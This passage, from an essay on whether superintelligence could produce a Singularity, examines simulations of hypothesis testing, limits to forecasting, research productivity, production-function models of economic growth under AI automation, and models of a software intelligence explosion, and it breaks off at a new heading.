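| Close to 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 times |

When good hypotheses are common, the ordinary agent often picks one by luck, so cleverness adds little. As good hypotheses become rarer, random picks almost never work, and each agent's success rate falls toward its value of *b*. The cleverer agent is therefore never more than nine times (0.9/0.1) as likely to succeed, however hard the problem is.

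Luuk then simulated whole research programmes. The pool contained 100 hypotheses that might be productive and 900 duds, and agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Each test took one unit of time in a fast world and 100 in a slow world. On average, an agent that always chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units in the fast world and 902 in the slow one, while the ordinary agent took 90.3 and 8,753. The ordinary agent in the fast world therefore finished about ten times sooner than the perfect agent in the slow world.

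These figures support Kelly less strongly than they seem to, because most of the result follows from the simulation's set-up. The perfect agent made about nine tests in either world, and each test took 100 times as long in the slow one, so a gap of roughly 100 times was bound to appear (it was 96). The simulation shows what follows if intelligence cannot change the length of a test, but Kelly and his critics disagree about whether it can.

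Luuk defends the assumption by pointing out that a faster method is itself a hypothesis, which researchers must test at the old speed. That is true, but they only have to test it once, and it speeds up every later test. Suppose the perfect agent in the slow world first spends 100 units on a method that cuts later tests to 10 units each. Nine tests then take 90 units, so the total is 190 instead of about 900. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

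The model also limits intelligence by fixing the list of hypotheses and having each test answer yes or no about only one of them. No agent can think of a new hypothesis, find a theory that makes half the tests unnecessary, or design an experiment that settles ten questions at once. Intelligence can therefore help only by avoiding wasted tests, and an agent that wastes none cannot improve further. Going from *b* = 0.9 to perfect choice sped up the simulated programmes by at most 12 per cent, which follows from defining intelligence on a scale that ends at 1. In one respect, however, the model overstates what intelligence can do, because its perfect agent knows which untested hypothesis will work. Anyone who really knew that would have little need to test it.

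The ceiling of nine also depends on the clever agent's competitor. It rises to 100 against a competitor with *b* = 0.009. Nobody has measured *b* for a human scientist, let alone for a superintelligence, so the model cannot show how large the real advantage would be.

Agents in the simulation also test one hypothesis at a time, so they can't make up for poor choices by running more tests at once. With 5 per cent of the pool productive, an ordinary agent running 15 tests at once would have the same 90 per cent chance of a success per round as the clever agent running one, provided the 15 tests were independent.

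Even as it stands, the model allows a large speed-up. If one unit of time is a day, so that a slow test takes 100 days, the ordinary agent finishes in 24 years and the clever one in 2.7.

### Events that nobody can foresee

More tries and better choices don't help when an outcome is truly unpredictable, and the clearest cause of such unpredictability is chaos. Lorenz, the meteorologist who calculated the two-week limit on weather forecasts, came across chaos by accident in 1961. To repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which had rounded one of them from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common.

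A system is chaotic if small errors grow in this way, by roughly the same factor in each equal stretch of time. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and that the forecast becomes useless once the error is 128 times its starting size. That takes seven doublings, or 14 days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately then adds only two days, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds about 20. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors about small things, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors about whole storms and soon spread to the larger scale. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before. More intelligence would not help much, because the forecaster would still need impossibly exact measurements.

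Engineers can often correct errors as they arise, so unpredictability does more harm to plans that nobody can correct later, such as a ten-year commitment to one technology.

Nobody has calculated a limit like Lorenz's for politics or business. Some of what seems unpredictable there is just poorly forecast. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues examined superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So skill let people forecast five times further ahead, at least on the kinds of question in the study.

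AI is now about as good at forecasting as the best people. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting news events, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. With hundreds of entrants, finishing first takes some luck, and the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

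A direct comparison is better evidence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best AI systems level with superforecasters on a separate test.

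This near-tie may mean that people and machines are both close to the limit of what anyone can know about the next few months, in which case even a superintelligence would do only slightly better. Or the machines, which closed a gap of 20 points in a year, may go on to overtake people. We can't tell which is true from one season of scores. If AI systems keep improving and then all stall at the same level, that would be a sign of a real limit.

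The contests are also weak evidence about long-range forecasts, which matter more to anyone deciding what research to pay for. Forecasts in the Metaculus Cup extend only four months ahead. A forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic told reporters that human judgement is still better over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test that properly. Developers may not have to wait, because they can already give a bot a snapshot of old data and ask it about events that have since happened, as often as they like. With a good enough snapshot from 2016, they could check ten-year forecasts in minutes, provided the model had not already learned the answers in training.

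## What happens when minds multiply and other resources do not?

Slow trials and bad luck delay individual projects, but a country has thousands of projects under way at once. AI could soon give it as many extra researchers as it has chips to run them on, without adding any laboratories, farmland or steel. There is no precedent for this, but economists have measured what happened when the number of human researchers grew, and they have a standard formula for an economy in which one input grows much faster than the others.

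### Eighteen times the effort

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wage of skilled workers, so a scientist who earns twice that wage counts as two.

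Their best-known case is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research effort rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the pace as in 1971. In farming, research on better maize and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 on the narrowest measure, and roughly five- to sevenfold on a broader one. Yields grew no faster overall. In medicine, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, but the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States did not quite double. For the American economy as a whole, they calculated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

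The decline looks worse in percentages than in absolute numbers. The first commercial microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300 more. By 2014, it meant adding billions. Percentages are still the natural measure for living standards, since a rise of $1,000 matters much less in a rich country than in a poor one.

The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. The economist Benjamin Jones has proposed another, that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The shortage of easy discoveries would slow AI too, but the need to learn more first would slow it much less, because a developer trains a system once and then copies it.

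Believers in intelligence can fairly reply that having more researchers is different from having better ones. Eighteen engineers of ordinary ability may all miss an idea that one exceptional engineer would see. The team's measure allows for spending on skill, but higher pay can buy only the skill that people have. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, answer that researchers also acquired far more computing power from the 1990s on, and that their productivity kept falling. But those computers mostly did calculations and searches that people had specified. We can infer little from their record about machines that can choose hypotheses, because they did not choose any themselves.

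The figures also give some support to believers in a singularity. In chips, each 1 per cent rise in research effort went with roughly a 5 per cent rise in transistor numbers. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each improvement would have added far more researchers than the next one required, and progress would have sped up. For the whole economy, a 1 per cent rise in effort brought only about a third of a per cent in productivity. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only the returns in chips were high enough for such a loop to accelerate on better ideas alone.

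### A million years of population growth

The longest record of population growth seems to show the opposite of what Bloom's team found. In "Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990" (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, and that everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which led to more people rather than richer ones. A larger population should therefore grow at a higher percentage rate.

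Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double. If its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on, and the population becomes infinite after 2,000 years. Estimates of the world's past population fit the early part of such a curve surprisingly well. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the curve, partly as a joke, and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day there were about 8.3 billion people. Growth had peaked at around 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then slowed, because families had fewer children as they became richer.

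Kremer also compared places that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the most people, nearly five per square kilometre. The Americas came next with about 0.4, then Australia with about 0.03. Tasmania had even simpler tools than Australia, and on tiny Flinders Island the people had died out.

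This is good evidence that more people eventually produce more ideas, and that ideas can overcome a fixed resource. The amount of land hardly changed, yet it fed a thousand times as many people. But estimates of prehistoric population are little better than guesses, and the sample is only a handful of separate regions. Europe and Asia also had more animals and plants worth domesticating. Most importantly, each new person had hands as well as a mind, and could plant a field or try out a tool. Kremer's history can't show what a billion extra minds without hands would achieve.

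### Wartime research and overdue inventions

The Second World War is a favourite example of research speeding up. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers as wartime inventions, and guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, though he admits the figure is subjective. The list is also too generous, because the war mostly sped up the work of turning known ideas into working machines. Britain had working radar stations before the war, a German jet flew days before it began, and chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938.

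Governments achieved this by adding everything at once. Anissimov himself mentions money, more scientists, harder work and close collaboration. The Manhattan Project spent about 4 per cent of its budget on Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bombs, and more than 80 per cent on the two sites that made the uranium and plutonium. The physicists had settled the design of the uranium bomb months before there was enough uranium to build one. The war therefore shows that research can go faster than its usual pace, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from thought.

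Inventions that came centuries after their materials were available are better evidence for the importance of intelligence. According to Anissimov, the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, while the telescope and the microscope are about 400 years old. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, had no equal for more than 1,400 years.

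Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A balloon that can lift a person takes hundreds of square metres of light, closely woven cloth, which was very expensive when people spun every thread by hand. For smallpox inoculation, Anissimov dates the same Indian text to about 750 BC instead of the eighth century AD, which adds some 1,500 years to the delay. The flying shuttle is more convincing. In 1733 the English weaver John Kay fitted a loom with a few pieces of wood and string that shot the thread across the cloth, so one person could weave wide cloth that had previously required two. People had been weaving for thousands of years, and a Roman carpenter could have understood every part of Kay's device.

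Cases like Kay's show that good ideas can go unnoticed for a very long time, although some of the delay may be due to a lack of interest rather than a lack of cleverness. They cannot show how many such ideas remain, since nobody can list the inventions that people are still missing. The inventions in these cases are also mostly simple devices that one person could build and test in a workshop, whereas a new cancer drug or power station needs much more than that.

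### A formula for lopsided growth

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. Let *Y* be output, *I* intelligence and *P* the physical inputs, such as machines, materials and manual work. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of intelligence. The constant-elasticity production function is

*Y* = [*a* *I*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *a*) *P*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

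The formula raises each input to a power, takes the weighted average of the results, and then undoes the power. The power depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, like a recipe and its ingredients, and substitutes when it is above 1, like a video call and a flight to a meeting.

Give both inputs equal weight and hold the physical input at 1. With σ = 0.5, the powers are all −1, and the formula becomes

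*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*I* + 0.5)

As intelligence grows, 0.5/*I* shrinks towards zero, so output approaches 2 and can never exceed it. With σ = 2, the formula becomes

*Y* = (0.5√*I* + 0.5)²

A hundredfold increase in intelligence then raises output about thirtyfold, to (5 + 0.5)², and output can keep growing without limit as intelligence increases. At exactly σ = 1, the formula simplifies, here to the square root of *I*.

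| Intelligence | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

The equation for σ = 0.5 is the same as Amdahl's law when half of the work cannot be sped up. An economist who assumes a σ of about 0.5 is therefore modeling the whole economy much like a research project with an unavoidable wait.

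Spending gives a clue to σ. When an input gets much cheaper, its share of spending grows if it can easily replace other inputs and shrinks if it cannot. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this to computers. A phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s, yet information technology has accounted for only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of American economic output since the mid-1980s. This suggests that computers have been complements to everything else. But until recently they could not do most office jobs at any price, so σ may be higher for AI.

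### Intelligence saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, apply the formula to AI by dividing the economy in two. The intelligence sector contains all work that someone could do remotely. The physical sector contains all work that requires physical presence, including work that also takes a lot of thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching. The physical sector acts on the world, and intelligence makes those actions less wasteful. Once nearly all the waste is gone, more intelligence adds almost nothing. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

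Saturation follows from setting σ below 1 while the physical sector does not grow. The paper uses 0.6, but nobody has measured σ between intelligence and physical work. It takes the figure from studies of how easily American factories replace workers with machines, reasoning that labour resembles intelligence and machinery resembles physical input. The comparison is loose, because factory workers do a lot of physical work and many modern machines contain computers.

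In one of their simulations, AI takes over all intelligence work within five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off, as displaced office workers move into physical jobs where AI makes them more productive. With σ raised to 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete but can then grow without limit.

The ceiling on output may be very high. The paper's baseline figures imply that unlimited AI, with no additional machinery, would eventually produce about 18 times the output of an economy that had automated none of its intelligence work. The authors guess that computers had already automated about 14 per cent of that work by 2018. From that starting point, output would rise about sixfold, which would take 90 years at the usual growth rate of 2 per cent. These multiples aren't forecasts, because the authors chose some of the weights only to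 illustrate how wages might move. But they show that output could grow enormously before levelling off, even though the paper presents this levelling off as an argument against the Singularity.

The paper also cites evidence that extra machine intelligence has done little so far. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point to yearly growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In a 2024 survey, Americans who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their working time, or 1.4 per cent averaged over all workers. The survey covered chatbots that answered questions, whereas the agents of 2026 finish a day's programming without help.

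### Weak links

Kremer also published a theory named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Many products need every step to go right, so one bad part can ruin the whole product. Charles Jones, who worked on the study of research productivity, has built a theory of automation on this idea of weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, imagine an economy made up of many tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Within a task, machines can replace people completely. Between tasks, σ is only 0.3, so plenty of one task hardly makes up for a lack of another. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

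(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so infinite free software would make the country about 1 per cent richer if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, or 2 per cent richer if it is 0.5. Cognitive work makes up an estimated third of the economy, and with σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at all of it would raise output by about 19 per cent. With the same σ, infinite productivity at 95 per cent of all tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold.

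The 19 per cent figure that economists quote depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The figure also rests on the assumption that displaced workers stay idle. Suppose they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. If other labour and capital each account for a third of the economy, the gain would rise from 19 per cent to about 48, which is still far from a Singularity.

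Jones and Tonetti then estimate that, since 1950, machines have improved at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that without any new automation after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth. They asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines' advantage over people in the rate of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

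Their forecasts include a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 per cent richer than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The paper is preliminary, and a version Jones was showing by May had growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast case.

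The leading theorists of weak links think an explosion is possible. In their model, weak links delay it, and only a task that machines can never do prevents it. Even the fast case takes decades because people still perform the last tasks, which hold back all the rest.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers only the period to 2030. In its most modest scenario, AI makes the American economy 1.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, and in the middle scenario 8.3 per cent larger. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is 32 per cent larger, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year.

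That is more than the 19 per cent that Jones and Tonetti get from automating all cognitive work infinitely well. The figure is higher partly because the newer model uses a σ of 0.5, lets displaced workers find other jobs and lets firms add capital. Faster research raises output per worker by well under 1 per cent in every scenario, because physical tasks hold research back and new ideas take time to add up. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a Singularity, however capable the AI is.

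### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually call growth explosive when it reaches around 30 per cent a year, about ten times the modern norm. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, set out the best-known case for such growth in "Explosive growth from AI automation" (2023).

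Doubling both the workers and the machines in an economy should roughly double its output. Today investment can add machines but not workers, so each additional machine adds less than the last, as when a firm buys more lorries than it has drivers. If AI and robots could do every job, investment would add workers too, and the extra output could be invested in still more of them. The larger workforce would also find more ideas, which everyone could use at once. This would restore the loop in Kremer's history, in which extra output led to more people. That loop broke when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, a limit that would not apply to machines.

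Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, including its tools and its share of the power supply, and produces $60,000 worth of goods a year. If society reinvests 20 per cent of output, each machine worker pays for $12,000 of new ones a year, while 5 per cent of its value, or $5,000, wears out. The workforce and the economy then grow by 7 per cent a year without any new ideas. If better designs halve the cost of a machine worker, growth rises to 19 per cent. If they halve it again, growth reaches 43 per cent.

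In such an economy, falling research productivity slows the acceleration of growth but does not prevent it. Once investment can multiply every input, any improvement raises the growth rate.

An essential input that nobody can multiply could limit growth. Suppose that land and minerals account for 5 per cent of the economy and their supply is fixed. With σ = 0.5, the weak-links formula limits output to 20 times its present level, even if everything else becomes infinitely abundant. Growth could still be explosive before output reaches that limit, and a twentyfold increase would equal about 150 years of growth at 2 per cent a year. Better technology might also get more out of the fixed input, as it did with farmland.

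Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

Sceptics can point out that American income per person has grown steadily since 1870, by about 2 per cent a year, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Perhaps each great invention merely kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. This record is a good reason to doubt that any single technology will change the trend, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can do every job, because all the earlier inventions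 left a great deal of work that only people could do.

### Where the two sides part

| Work | σ | Who does physical work | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kording and Marinescu | 0.6 | People, with a fixed stock of machines | Output levels off |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | 0.3 | People and machines, with slow automation | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | 0.3 | People and machines, with fast automation | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
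| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | Mostly people, with no rapid advance in robotics | 15% growth in 2030 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Varies | Machines, if AI can broadly replace labour | 30% growth or more is plausible |

Much of the argument is about σ, which matters only while something essential stays scarce. If intelligence and physical inputs both double, the formula gives double the output whether σ is 0.3 or 3. Kording and Marinescu hold the physical sector fixed and correctly derive saturation, while Erdil and Besiroglu let it grow and correctly derive an explosion.

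In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the difference from Jones's view to robots. In the blogger's view, robots will match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, and the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labour. Jones and Tonetti think people may still be doing some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient with dementia at night. The blogger replies that an economy can expand without automating every such job. That is a fair point about professional sport but less so about wiring.

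The forecast for 2030 depends on AI progressing at physical tasks as it has at cognitive ones. Prices give some reason to doubt this. Kording and Marinescu report that the cost of getting AI to do a given task has been halving about every six months. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving every 13 years. But most of those robots repeated a few fixed movements, so their price is a poor guide to what a factory would pay for one that could learn a new job. Better software could make the same metal arm worth far more, but manufacturers would still have to build each arm.

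## Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

AI research doesn't need robot arms because its experiments run on computers. When a company finds a better way to train or run its models, it can use the improvement almost immediately on the chips it already has. A software intelligence explosion would consist entirely of such improvements, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. The stock is growing fast, but assuming it is fixed isolates what software could do alone.

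The feedback loop would run like this:

1. An AI system becomes good enough to do an AI researcher's job.
2. The company runs many copies of it on its chips.
3. The copies find better algorithms, training data and code.
4. With these improvements, the same chips can run more copies, or cleverer ones.
5. The larger or cleverer workforce finds the next improvements.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce in step 2 could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. That would be enough for 20 million AI workers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also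 counts all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, including what its customers now use.

Even 20 million new researchers might speed up progress only once. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement expands the workforce by more than enough to offset how much harder the next one is.

### The growth equation

Most researchers who study this loop start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

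d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, a company gets the same performance from half as much computing power. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, *L* is research labour, and δ is a constant that converts labour into progress.

The power λ allows for the loss from working in parallel. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The power β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows its effect:

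percentage growth rate of *A* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

As *A* rises, the growth rate falls unless research labour rises too. Companies have kept up the pace by hiring more people. Once AI does all the research, labour grows with software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *C* is the fixed amount of computing power, then *L* = *CA*, and the equation becomes

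percentage growth rate of *A* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the loop gradually loses force. Researchers usually write the condition as

*r* = λ/β > 1

where *r*, the returns to research effort, is the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1 per cent growth in research effort. Suppose that λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.75, and each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

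The equation describes AI researchers that become cheaper and more numerous, but not cleverer. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. (Ord's *r* is a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

### Is *r* above 1?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges are 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

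Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to project how fast progress would accelerate after full automation. Each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today. This assumes that *r* stays the same and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing for experiments, holds research back.

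The λ value of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's equation normally limits λ to 1 because people duplicate one another's work. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged but increases the time until progress is ten times as fast from 17 months to 32. An estimate of *r* can therefore suggest whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon.

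The history behind the estimates is also a poor guide to what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because AI companies' computing power grew quickly during that period. Some software improvements bring large gains only in large training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of the scale of training. If that is right, part of the apparent gain from better software depended on buying more chips, and *r* would be lower if companies could not add more.

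Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates of *r* ignore improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as further training or better tools. They also count researchers without considering that one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Ho and Whitfill themselves think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. They measured research labour by counting people who published papers in each field, which misses work that spilled over from neighbouring fields. Their results make an accelerating loop plausible, but a forecast dated to the month needs much better evidence.

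### Thinking versus experiments

The equation leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added it with the production function economists use for lopsided growth. Its inputs here are research labour and research computing, and σ again measures how easily one replaces the other.

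If σ is above 1, plenty of thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and an explosion still depends on *r* exceeding 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion too.

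To estimate σ, they collected figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave 27 observations, one per company for each year with data. If a company can easily replace people with computing, it should buy much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. By this test, σ was 2.58, which makes people and computing strong substitutes.

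Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more large experiments.

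The results diverge because AI models grew so much. If a company acquires ten times as much computing power for research, but its newest model takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Over the decade, a unit of computing became far cheaper relative to wages, while a near-full-size experiment became more expensive. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their money on computing. That growing share suggests that computing can substitute for researchers if its price is measured per unit, which fell, but that the two are complements if its price is measured per experiment, which rose.

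The estimate near zero rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for the split between research and training came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10 per cent of research and development computing and experiments took the rest. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

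Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but much less if they use the savings to build a more capable model and then have to test ideas on equally advanced models.

The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Developers can already predict some results this way, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If AI researchers learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. Intelligence would then directly reduce the need for chips.

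Companies could settle much of this by experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing their progress. Replacing some of the people with AI agents could save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Even if computing becomes the bottleneck, the limit could be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. A commenter on the post objected that the ratio of labour to computing has already changed by several orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck.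 Davidson found this a persuasive argument against a low limit in the simple version of the model, but less persuasive where the scarce input is near-full-size experiments.

### Three months or fifteen seconds

If *r* stays above 1, the growth equation predicts that software will become infinitely efficient in a finite time. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, progress is ten times as fast as today after 17 months, and efficiency becomes infinite two months later. They acknowledge that real constraints rule this out. Ord explains mathematically how one of those constraints works.

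The equation treats each improvement as if it immediately helped to produce the next. But an AI system needs time, which Ord calls the generation time, to produce its improved successor. A curve can reach a vertical asymptote, the date at which it would become infinite, only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite.

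The table compares generations that always last three months with ones that start at three months and halve each time.

| Generation | Completed after, if fixed | Completed after, if halving | Length of that generation, if halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 1 year | 5.6 months | 11 days |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 5.99 months | 4 hours |
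| 20 | 5 years | just under 6 months | 15 seconds |

Suppose each generation is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes three months, AI is 16 times as capable after one year and about a million times as capable after five, but its capability always remains finite. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, capability passes every finite level before the end of the sixth month. This would happen even if each generation added the same fixed amount of capability, because there would be infinitely many generations.

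Each generation can be shorter than the last without producing an asymptote. If the generations lasted 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, the total time would grow without limit.

A fifteen-second generation is hard to imagine when training runs take months. Some improvement loops avoid a full run by training an existing model further or rewriting the software tools around it. Ord points out that some of these loops take only seconds, but thinks they cover so little of what makes a good AI researcher that their gains would soon run out. More efficient training could also shorten the main runs, though nobody knows by how much.

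Ord therefore expects that an intelligence explosion would speed up for a while, settle into steady but very fast exponential growth once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. This argues strongly against growth that literally reaches infinity, which hardly anyone defends, but much less strongly against a Singularity in the sense of change too fast for people to follow. If generations could get no shorter than a week and each brought a 10 per cent improvement, AI would become about 140 times as capable in a year, on whatever scale the improvement was measured.

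### A hundred Einsteins

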